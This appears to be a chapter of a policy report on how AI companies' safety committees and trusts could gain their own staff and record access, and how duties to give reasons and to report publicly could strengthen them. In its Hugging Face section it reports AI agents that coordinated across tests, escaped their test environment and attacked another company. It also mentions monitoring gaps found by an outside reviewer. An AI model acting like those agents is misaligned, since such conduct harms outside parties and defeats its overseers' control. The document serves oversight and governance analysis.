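Since 2002, American law has given the committees that oversee listed companies' accounts the right to hire their own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay whatever the committee decides is appropriate. An AI company could give its safety committee the same right by copying a few sentences from that law.

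An enforcer needs both its own lawyers and access to records, as the experience of inspectors general shows. The law gave inspectors general access to all of their departments' records. But from 2010 the FBI withheld some, including grand jury material, from the Justice Department's inspector general, and in 2015 the department's lawyers concluded that the law did not entitle him to everything he wanted. Congress had to pass another law in 2016 to restore his access. He had his own counsel, who could contest the department's reading, but nobody outside the department could settle the dispute quickly.

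### Borrowed staff and hired assessors

A company can lend its enforcer employees or pay outside experts to examine the company's work, but both fall short of giving the enforcer its own staff and advisers.

| | Employee on loan | Assessor under contract to the company | Enforcer's own employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end the work | The company | The company, within the contract | The enforcer |
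| Who decides what to examine | Usually the company | Both, by negotiation | The enforcer |
| Main advantage | Knows the systems and the people | Brings outside expertise and a reputation to protect | Has no reason to please the company |
| Main drawback | Returns to a manager who may resent the advice | Sees what the contract allows | Takes time to learn how the company works |

Employees on loan from the company are useful for explaining how a system works, but much less useful for deciding whether management has made a mistake, because their next promotion depends on management.

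OpenAI began a trial of the contract arrangement on 16 November 2026, when it announced "embedded assessors" from four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors cannot read employees' Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

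The terms also limit what Apollo can publish. According to Apollo's account, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by early December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation.

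These are better terms than outsiders usually get, and the assessors may well find serious problems. But a company that sets the scope of an examination can leave out the part that worries it most. An enforcer's own employee wouldn't have to negotiate for access if the governing documents gave them a right to it.

### The Safety and Security Committee's record and resources

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was originally much closer to management than it is now. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024 as a body that would make recommendations to the full board, with Altman among its leaders. Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* reported that it had three outside directors and six employees, including Altman. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight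 committee under Zico Kolter. This made it independent of management, but also removed the members who worked on OpenAI's technology every day.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that, besides formally requesting a delay twice, the committee had asked many other times for information or data before its final review, and that this had also delayed models. These requests are good evidence that members do more than approve what they receive. They also show that the committee, which has no staff, asks the company for more material when it has doubts and waits to receive it.

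The committee could get more help through OpenAI's duty to supply the Foundation with staff and resources. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that this support could include information and access to employees under the Support and Services Agreement. Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell who decides how much help is enough or whether the committee can choose its own people. If OpenAI meets its obligation by lending employees, the committee would gain expertise but little independence from the company.

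In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of dedicated oversight staff and rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to supply resources. The Foundation had been hiring, but for grants and general operations. It recruited Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, to lead its work on resilience to AI, and Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on life sciences. It still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, described the Foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

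The lack of public evidence is some reason to think the committee has no help. OpenAI could easily name any lawyers or analysts working for the committee, and the Foundation did announce its grantmakers. But the committee may still have help that OpenAI has never mentioned.

The main known change since then is Paul Christiano's arrival on the committee in September. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance", and put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% within three years. He can understand technical reports that most company directors could not, but he is one member with another job and does not replace a staff. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that appeared about a year after the restructuring, credited OpenAI for the appointment but still questioned whether the committee had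 enough support.

### When the committee learned of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The governance question is when OpenAI's managers and the committee each learned that something was wrong. The dates come mostly from Not For Private Gain and OpenAI's own announcements.

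| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in separate tests start to exchange messages. A team notices that month but does not see the significance. |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders connect suspicious activity to a test and advise that stopping it is "not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI repairs. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an AI agent has attacked it. |
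| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible, and that it is regularly briefing the committee on new controls. |
| 24 July | OpenAI states that the committee is overseeing its review. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR and Redwood Research publish a separate investigation. |

Accounts of the discovery differ. Not For Private Gain, relying on Reuters, wrote that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face made the incident public. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team discovered the activity internally.

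The first public sign that the committee knew anything is the announcement of 21 July, 24 days after the responders' advice and ten weeks after the agents began communicating. The committee may have known earlier. OpenAI has not said when it first told the members or whether it consulted them before resuming the tests on 7 July.

A committee that mainly reviews releases could easily have missed all of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the model that did most to drive the intrusion was an internal research model. OpenAI has said it never intended to release that model, so no release review would have brought it to the committee's attention. The restructuring agreements also let the committee oversee how OpenAI develops models, but to use that power it needs someone who follows the testing from week to week.

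Two employees had warned OpenAI executives months before the attack that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to keep releases on schedule, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). A committee with its own staff would have given those employees somewhere else to take their warning. But OpenAI's responders saw the activity on 27 June and misjudged it, and the committee's analyst might have made the same mistake. Staff would have improved the odds that the committee heard in time, but they might not have prevented the attack.

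Overseeing the review was also a large job, because the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A member who spent one minute on each would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 full working weeks. AI tools can do much of the sorting, but a committee without staff would probably have to rely on OpenAI for both the tools and the employees to run them.

OpenAI meanwhile dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks and might have informed the committee, and gave the team's work to other groups. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (OECD, 2026) places this after the incident, while *OpenAI Report Card* places it just before. In October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had dismissed three safety employees involved in investigating the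 incident. The employees and OpenAI have exchanged public statements about the dismissals, which may have been justified. But a committee that depends on the company's safety employees can lose its best sources through decisions it has no part in.

Congress and several regulators also began asking questions. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, objected that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the company had not released the logs. The committee is better placed than either lawmaker to see the unredacted report and the logs, if it has people who can understand them.

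### The advisers of Anthropic's trust

Much less is public about who advises the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees can ordinarily hire lawyers and other experts at a trust's expense. But this trust's stock carries no economic rights, so it produces no income to pay advisers, and the money presumably has to come from Anthropic. The unpublished trust agreement may settle how much the trustees can spend and whether Anthropic can refuse to pay.

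The trust's main power is to choose directors, so it needs a different kind of help than OpenAI's committee does. A small office could keep a list of candidates, check their conflicts of interest and interview people who have worked with them. The trust's fourth board seat stood empty for months in 2026, and such an office might have helped fill it sooner. The trust also needs a way to learn about safety decisions without relying on its directors or the chief executive, so that it can judge whether those directors are doing well.

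### What happened when Congress hired its own experts

Before the 1970s, the United States Congress depended heavily on the President's budget office for estimates of what policies would cost. In 1974, during a dispute with President Richard Nixon over spending, Congress created the Congressional Budget Office. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director, and the President has no say.

The office's best-known test came in 1994, when President Bill Clinton's administration expected its health plan to cut the federal deficit by almost $60 billion over six years. The office estimated that the plan would instead increase the deficit by about $70 billion. Clinton's party controlled Congress, so the office was contradicting its own employers' side as well as the White House. With only the administration's figures, Congress might have suspected that they were optimistic, but it would have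 struggled to show by how much.

The political scientists Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower studied presidents' executive orders from 1905 to 2013. They treated the mid-1940s as the point when Congress became much better able to check a president, partly because its committees gained permanent professional staff. Before then, presidents issued more orders when the opposing party controlled Congress, but afterwards they issued fewer when it did. This fits the idea that opponents restrain an executive only if they have the capacity to respond. But much else changed in the 1940s, including the size of the government and the role of the presidency, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of staff.

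Congress also had advantages that a safety committee lacks. It writes the laws, controls the budget, and has full-time members. Staff made an already strong institution better informed, but they might do less for a committee of five people who meet occasionally.

### Staff who come to think like the company

An enforcer's employees may spend more time with the company than the enforcer's members do, so they may adopt the company's outlook sooner. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine how it supervised large banks. He interviewed about two dozen people in 2009 and found that examiners often deferred to the banks. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. Interviews can't measure how common this was, but it happened even though the examiners did not work for the banks.

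Bank regulators commonly rotate examiners for this reason. Rotation at an AI company would take a lot of staff time, because a new analyst might need months to understand the company's systems. An easier precaution is to give staff an office away from the company and let them visit when they need to.

Recruitment is a harder problem because the field is small. METR grew out of the research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, another of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. These ties do not make their work unreliable, but an enforcer that excluded everyone with a past connection would have hardly anyone left to hire. It could instead hire a mix of former insiders and people from fields such as aviation safety or auditing, who know less about models but are used to asking awkward questions. It could also require staff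 to sell their shares in AI companies.

### Insulation and information

Distance from the company can also leave an enforcer less well informed. The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira modeled this problem for ordinary boards in 2007. In their model, a chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. The chief executive fears interference more from a more independent board, and so tells it less. Stockholders can therefore be better off with a board that is somewhat friendly to the chief executive.

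The result depends on the chief executive's ability to choose what to disclose. A right to inspect the company's records limits that ability but doesn't remove it, because managers who expect an unfriendly reader can write less down and settle difficult questions in conversation. This is a good reason to let the enforcer's staff interview employees as well as read files.

In a study published in 2008, political scientists examined a related question in American state environmental agencies. They compared how much each agency's design insulated it from elected officials with how much access to regulators interest groups reported in a survey. Groups reported less access to the more insulated agencies, but only if the information they offered was less valuable.

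This finding is partly reassuring for an AI company's enforcer. The company has the most valuable information, so insulation probably wouldn't cut the enforcer off from the company. But the people who lost access were those with less to offer, and at an AI company they might be users, small research groups or members of the public. The enforcer could end up hearing from the company as much as before and from its critics less. The study measured insulation from politicians, not from industry, and relied on the groups' own reports, so it can only suggest what would happen at a private company. A staff member whose job is to seek out critics would be an inexpensive safeguard.

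### The cost of a permanent staff

A large permanent staff develops interests of its own. Its managers will want a bigger budget, and its analysts have reason to find risks, since a year without findings makes their jobs look unnecessary. They may ask for one more test before every release, since asking does them little harm. The staff also chooses what committee members read, so a part-time committee that once relied on the company's summaries could come to rely on its staff's.

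Keeping the permanent staff small limits this. The $10 million yearly budget in the earlier endowment example would pay for twelve people at $500,000 each and leave $4 million for lawyers, computing and experts hired for a single question. From the 1970s, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment worked in a similar way on a larger scale, with about 140 permanent employees and panels of outside experts for each study. Congress, which the office served, was able to close it in 1995 by ending its funding, a decision many scientists regretted.

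An AI company's enforcer should be able to dismiss its own staff, and should keep hearing from the company's managers directly, so that it doesn't depend on either group for all its information. Fixed staff contracts of three or four years would force it to reconsider each post, and the company should have no vote on renewal.

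## Duties to give reasons and to report in public

A committee with its own staff can learn a lot about an AI company without telling the public any of it. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because the law requires companies to publish so little.

A duty to give reasons applies to a single decision, so a committee that blocks a model must explain that decision. A duty to report covers a period, usually a year, and applies even if nothing dramatic happened. Either duty can bind the company or the enforcer.

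| | The company explains | The enforcer explains |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | Why it rejected the enforcer's advice or refused a request for records | Why it blocked a model, or stayed silent about a disputed one |
| A whole period | How far it advanced its mission, and how it dealt with its enforcer | What it examined, what it asked for and how often it intervened |

An enforcer is harder to ignore when the company has a duty to answer it in public. Anthropic's trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, as Kahn noted. If the leaders had to publish a reply whenever they rejected that advice, they would have to give reasons they could defend.

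Requiring enforcers to explain their decisions limits entrenchment without giving the company power to dismiss them. A trustee who explains her vote badly keeps her seat, but the other trustees can consider her explanation when they decide whether to renew her term. An attorney general can also use a committee's explanation to decide whether to investigate. The requirement achieves much less if nobody with power over the enforcer reads the explanations.

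Written reasons also help to detect capture that happens because the committee has come to share the company's outlook. On the day of a release, this kind of capture is hard to tell from honest agreement. After two years and several releases, outsiders can compare the committee's explanations with what the models did and see whether its mistakes nearly always favoured the company.

### How American courts test an agency's reasons

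The leading American case is about car safety. In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people without their having to do anything. In 1981, under a new President, the road safety agency cancelled the requirement before it took effect, and insurers sued. The agency had said that carmakers now planned to use automatic belts in nearly all their cars, that owners could detach most of these belts, and that the rule might therefore save few lives.

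In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency. All nine justices agreed that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags, which drivers can't unbuckle. Five also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly, because people who have to act to detach a belt, rather than to fasten it, may leave it attached out of inertia.

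The Court did not decide whether the rule was a good one. It asked whether the agency had looked at the relevant evidence and connected it rationally to the decision. An agency fails this test if it:

- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- ignores an important part of the problem
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of expert opinion

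Courts also judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't offer new ones later. An agency that loses can usually reconsider and may reach the same result with a better explanation. In this case the government issued a new rule in 1984 that phased in automatic protection.

An arbitrator could apply much the same standard to an AI company's safety committee without being an expert on AI. Suppose the committee approved a model because it had passed every test for dangerous skills, but did not mention in its written reasons that the model had escaped from one of those tests. The arbitrator could send the decision back because the committee had ignored an important part of the problem, without deciding whether the model was safe.

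The test works best when the reviewer can see records as well as the explanation. In 2019 the Supreme Court reviewed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's reason for wanting to ask about citizenship on the census. He had said that the Justice Department needed the answers to protect voting rights, but internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a department to request it. The Court rejected his explanation as contrived, though it would have looked respectable without the documents.

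Strict review can discourage the decisions that are hardest to defend. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who studied the history of the US road safety agency, argued in 1990 that court challenges had pushed it away from writing safety rules and toward ordering recalls, which were easier to defend. Similarly, a safety committee that had to write a hundred pages to block a model, but only one to approve it, would have a reason to approve. The committee should therefore have to justify either decision in the same detail.

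### Explaining a decision not to act

A failure to act is harder to review because there may be no decision to explain. American courts usually do not review it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the federal drug regulator to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The regulator declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce the law.

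A formal request can make an agency's inaction reviewable in court. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and in 2003 the agency refused. Because the law required the agency to respond to such petitions, a court could review the refusal. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the agency had relied on policy considerations outside the statute instead of addressing whether the gases endangered the public.

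An AI company could give its employees, and perhaps some outside researchers, a similar right to petition the enforcer. The enforcer could still decline to act, but it would have to explain why within a fixed time. With this right, the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack could have sent the same warning to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and received a written answer. To keep the workload manageable, the enforcer could answer similar petitions together and dismiss trivial ones in a sentence.

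The enforcer should also have to explain itself after some events, even if no one has petitioned it. For example, if a company's own tests place a model in its highest risk category, the enforcer could have to publish either the conditions it imposed or its reasons for imposing none.

### Trustees who may keep their reasons private

Trust law, by contrast, does not by default require trustees to explain their discretionary decisions. In *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), the trustees of a family settlement had decided to distribute its capital. The founder's daughter thought her share too small and asked for the trustees' minutes, agendas and letters. The English Court of Appeal held that beneficiaries can generally see documents about the trust's property, but that trustees need not disclose their reasons for using a discretionary power, or documents that would reveal those reasons.

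The judges thought trustees could not do a confidential job if they might have to defend every choice to a disappointed relative. Disclosure could also cause family quarrels and lead sensible people to refuse to serve.

*Re Beloved Wilkes' Charity* (1851) shows how the rule can discourage trustees from giving reasons. The trustees had to select a boy to educate for the clergy, with a preference for boys from certain parishes. They chose a boy from elsewhere and gave no reasons. The judge refused to interfere without evidence of dishonesty, but he added that if trustees do state their reasons, a court can examine them and correct a mistake. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise trustees not to explain their decisions.

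These cases do not bind American courts, which tend to give beneficiaries more information. But the right to information generally belongs to beneficiaries, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries in the ordinary sense. In October 2026 loops also noted that the trust had no duty to make public filings. A government agency in the trustees' position would have to explain its choice of four directors at one of the world's most valuable companies. The general law of trusts probably wouldn't require the trustees to explain anything to the public, so a duty to do so would have to come from the trust agreement or their own practice.

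The arguments for secrecy in a family trust apply only weakly to a trust that enforces an AI company's mission. It has no family to protect from quarrels, and its beneficiaries will never meet a trustee. A more serious worry is that prominent people may be harder to recruit if they have to justify every vote in public. The trustees could address this by publishing one explanation for the whole body without disclosing how each member voted.

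### Meta's duty to answer its Oversight Board

Meta has been under a duty to respond publicly to its Oversight Board for several years. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding, although in the amended trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2023) the parties that fund the board state only that they *intend* to follow them. The board can also make broader recommendations about Meta's policies. Meta can refuse these, but it must reply to each one in public, originally within 30 days and now within 60.

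The board has made more than 300 recommendations since 2021. By its own count, Meta has carried out about three-quarters of them, at least in part, or reported progress on them. That is a high figure for advice Meta can reject, but it covers very different responses. The board distinguishes recommendations that Meta has *shown*, through published information, to be implemented from those that Meta only claims to have implemented or describes as work it was already doing. Many recommendations are for clearer wording in a rule, which takes Meta little effort. The figure also doesn't show how many changes Meta would have made anyway.

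Outsiders learn more about the board's relationship with Meta when the company refuses a recommendation. In 2023 the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta had to remove the video and did, but it refused to suspend the accounts, saying that this would not be consistent with its policies. Anyone could read both sides' arguments and judge which was better.

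The board also reports how many of its questions Meta won't answer. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions and reported that the company declined to answer seven and only partly answered two. Some of the unanswered questions were about how Facebook's design might have spread Trump's posts. Because the board published the refusals, readers could see what information it lacked.

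A similar rule would suit an AI company's enforcer when it gives advice. But if the enforcer can block a release, 60 days is too long, and the company should have to answer before it releases the model.

### What a thin explanation cost OpenAI's board

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Employees and investors had to decide within days whether to believe the board, with almost no evidence to go on. OpenAI's chief operating officer soon told staff that the dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to problems with safety or finances, which made it look even less justified.

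The board had more specific reasons than it first gave. In May 2024, six months after Altman returned as chief executive, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, described some of them in an interview. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

A fuller explanation might not have saved the directors. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company's success, so they had reason to want Altman back whatever he had done. The directors may also have feared a lawsuit, or wanted to protect the people who had confided in them. But they could easily have prepared two or three documented examples. An enforcer that expects to use its strongest power should write down its reasons first, partly because it may discover that they aren't good enough.

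### Delaware's periodic statement and OpenAI's annual report

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's business. Delaware requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. The statement must cover the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The company chooses the standards and assesses its own performance. It does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

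Even a clear legal duty to report may have little effect if nobody enforces it. Some other states require benefit corporations, their version of the public benefit corporation (PBC), to publish a report every year. J. Haskell Murray, a business law scholar, examined an early group of these companies in 2015 and found that fewer than one in ten had complied. Most were small, though, and a large AI company would attract more attention if it missed a deadline.

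OpenAI accepted a stricter duty in its restructuring agreements. The California Attorney General obtained the company's promise to publish "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". The attorney general can take a dispute about this promise to court.

OpenAI had published no such report by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance. The group expected the first one soon because the restructuring was finalised in late October 2025. The memorandum sets no calendar date, so OpenAI could argue that any report published in 2026 would be on time.

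The promise has two weaknesses besides its vague deadline. First, it asks the company to "demonstrate" progress, which almost invites a list of achievements. Second, it binds the company, and nothing in the memorandum requires the Foundation or the SSC to publish an account of its own. Not For Private Gain tried to fill the gap by proposing eight topics for the first report:

- what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision
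- when and how the SSC has used its authority, including over the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack
- how much money, staff and access to technology the committee has received
- how the committee learned of safety incidents, and what it did about them
- how directors who sit on both boards handle their two sets of duties
- how OpenAI would carry out its old promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first
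- whether the Foundation and the SSC would keep their powers if OpenAI listed its shares
- how the company's board decides which of its directors are independent

The list comes from critics of the restructuring and emphasizes oversight rather than what OpenAI has done for the public. A company could reasonably want to report on both. But OpenAI can publicize its achievements in other ways, while these questions mostly concern facts that only OpenAI or the Foundation can supply.

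Not For Private Gain's review of 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements shows how much public information is missing. It rated OpenAI "compliant" with five. It rated another eight "presumed compliant", mostly because it had found no sign of a breach but no direct confirmation of compliance. One of the five "compliant" ratings was for the SSC's power to require safety measures, based on Zico Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial about two delays. The public's best evidence that the committee uses its powers therefore came from a lawsuit, and it doesn't include which models the committee delayed or why.

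The attorneys general know more than the public does. OpenAI must give California's attorney general the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, and its leaders must meet regularly with his office. These duties may be enough to get a serious breach corrected, but everyone else must rely on officials who may be busy with other cases.

### What Anthropic and its trust publish

For three years, outsiders had to judge Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from summaries. AI Lab Watch criticised this secrecy in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

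The trust agreement became public on 26 October 2026 as one of 33 exhibits to the registration statement Anthropic filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anyone can now check the company's summaries of the trust against the agreement. loops had also asked Anthropic to publish its voting agreement. Rijo's list of exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement and an agreement with the founders, but nothing titled "voting agreement".

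The timing suggests that the stock market listing did more for transparency than three years of criticism. A company that sells shares to the public normally has to file its important contracts, and loops had predicted that the trust agreement might appear this way. But securities law protects investors, who need to know things like who elects the board. The public may also want to know whether the trustees objected to a release, even if the objection had no effect on the share price.

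Anthropic has also begun to report on its mission, starting with its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and promises a new report every year. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, wrote in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". In the main part, Anthropic assesses itself against five goals, which the accompanying web page, *Public Benefit Report*, calls pillars. One is that the technical problems of AI safety "are solved", and another is that everyone shares AI's benefits. The trust wrote a two-page commentary at the end.

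| | Delaware's rule for PBCs | OpenAI's promised report | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | At least every two years | At least every year | Every year, by Anthropic's own promise |
| Audience | Stockholders | The public | The public |
| Subject | The board's objectives, standards, facts and assessment | Progress toward the mission | Five goals that Anthropic chose |
| Author | The company | The company | The company, with a closing commentary from the trust |

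The foreword illustrates how a mission report can become publicity. The early examples of progress it gives include Claude's work on new proteins, help with an Ebola outbreak and discovery of more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. These may be real benefits, but a company with no interest in its mission would also want to advertise them. The number of flaws found also doesn't show how many have been fixed.

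A different problem with the five goals is that they describe the state of the world. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic controls some outcomes directly but can influence others only by working with governments and other organisations. Democracies may keep or lose their lead in AI, for example, for reasons that have little to do with Anthropic. Goals about the company's own conduct would make it easier to tell whether it had failed.

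Ordinary corporate reports contain no commentary like the trust's. That commentary would be more useful if an office the company doesn't run published it separately, on a fixed date, because readers can't be sure how freely an enforcer is speaking when it speaks through the company it oversees. At present, even news about the trustees reaches the public through the company, as when Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment on its own website.

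### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Outside review can show how far to trust a company's account of itself. Anthropic concluded in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals was low. METR, which tests advanced AI models, published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 20 October.

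METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

An enforcer needs to know whether the risk is low because of safeguards or because of the models' limited abilities. If safeguards keep it low, a more capable model with the same safeguards may also be fairly safe, but if the models' limits do, that reassurance no longer holds once Anthropic trains a better model. A trustee who read only the conclusion could miss this difference.

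METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing what its monitors miss could help someone evade them. But leaving the examples out gave readers too favourable an impression, and only someone who had seen the full version could tell them so.

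Anthropic deserves some credit, because METR could not have published this criticism without access to the withheld material. But METR's review is a limited safeguard. It covered one section of one report, and a company that dislikes a review can grant less access next time. The trust or a similar body could reduce that risk by choosing the reviewer and guaranteeing access in advance.

### Four objections

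Critics of disclosure rules expect boilerplate, meaning safe phrases that could appear in anyone's report. Some evidence for this comes from Britain, where the corporate governance code lets a listed company depart from a recommended practice if it explains why. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud examined 245 companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that many of those that departed from the code gave standard, uninformative explanations, and some gave none. Stockholders seldom objected, although the code relied on them to do so.

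Disclosures required by law can reveal important facts even when most of the document is boilerplate. Mowshowitz described filings like Anthropic's registration statement as mostly repetitive, but his close reading also led him to conclude that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The best protection against boilerplate is to ask questions with specific answers, such as how many requests the company refused. If the company is asked only to describe its commitment to oversight, it will answer with a paragraph of good intentions.

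Another objection is that members will speak less freely if they expect the public to read what they say. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tested this using a change at the Federal Reserve. Its interest-rate committee recorded its meetings, but until 1993 most members did not know that staff had kept the transcripts. That year, the Fed agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. The researchers used software to analyse what members said before and after the change, comparing newcomers with experienced members, who had less need to build a reputation. After the change, newcomers covered more topics and used more data, but took less part in the back-and-forth of discussion. The researchers concluded that the better preparation outweighed the lost spontaneity.

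Unlike economists preparing to discuss interest rates, committee members who suspect that a company has misled them may need to voice doubts they can't yet prove. It makes sense to publish the committee's decision and reasons promptly but keep the discussion private, perhaps for several years.

A public report could show rivals how a company trains its models, or show attackers which security flaws remain open. This danger is easy to exaggerate, because few of the facts that outsiders need about an enforcer, such as the size of its staff, would help either group.

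The exhibits to Anthropic's filing offer a partial model for documents that do contain secrets. Rijo reported that Anthropic had blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, including prices for computer chips and the revenue targets tied to some of Google's funding. Each redaction carries the same mark and cites the rule that lets a company omit confidential information that is not material, so readers can see where something is missing. But that rule was written for investors, and a fact can be immaterial under it and still matter to the mission. An AI company's enforcer should therefore have an organization like METR read the full version and state publicly whether the missing parts change the conclusions.

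The last objection is that reports are publicity, and even an honest one helps a company look responsible. A polished annual report could satisfy the public with little supervision behind it, just as Richard Olney expected in 1892 that the railroad commission would. This is a good reason to decide what the report must contain before anyone knows whether the year's answers will make the company look good.

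### Figures that outsiders can check

A useful report could be short. It would contain the same figures every year, even when they are zero, so that readers would notice if a figure were missing. Very little of this information is public for OpenAI's committee.

| Figure | What is public about the SSC |
|---|---|
| Releases it reviewed | No count |
| Delays or safeguards it formally required | Two delays, without dates or reasons |
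| Decisions the company overrode | None known; Kolter testified that he had met no resistance |
| Requests for information, and how many the company refused | "Many" requests, with no count of refusals |
| People working for it | No public evidence of any as of September 2026 |
| Recusals | No count |
| Days between the company's discovery of an incident and its notice to the committee | Not disclosed, even for the Hugging Face attack |

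The public report should give the number of reviews as well as the number of delays, because two delays in five reviews would suggest a demanding committee, while two in fifty might suggest a relaxed one or a careful company. It should also give both the number of requests for information and the number refused, since a year with no refusals could mean that the company was open or that the committee asked for nothing. A sentence or two about each refusal would also help, because a refusal to share a model's test results matters more than a refusal to share a routine administrative document.

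The staff figure would show who is responsible for a shortage. Under the California memorandum, if the company and the Foundation disagree about what resources the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board has the final say. If a committee has no staff, the Foundation's directors might therefore be as responsible as the company.

Publishing recusals would help outsiders judge conflicts of interest that they otherwise learn about too late. A published record could show when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Anthropic began discussing the job he left the trust to take, and whether he recused himself from the trust's decisions after that. It might well show that everyone behaved properly.

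People who know they are judged by a figure may try to improve the figure instead of the work. To look energetic, a committee could request dozens of documents it doesn't need, and a company could answer every request on time but with unusable files. To discourage this, an outside reviewer could pick a few requests at random each year and check what the committee asked for, what it received and whether it used the answer.

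The company and the enforcer should also publish their figures separately. If a committee reports that the company refused four requests and the company reports that it refused none, a journalist or an attorney general can start by investigating the discrepancy.

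## Several enforcers with overlapping powers

An enforcer with a secure term, its own money and its own staff can still fail. A designer can prepare for this by giving several enforcers power over the same company, so that one can act when another does not. This helps only if they don't all tend to fail at once. Adding enforcers also makes it more likely that one of them will stop the company for a bad reason.

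### How an overseer and a company collude

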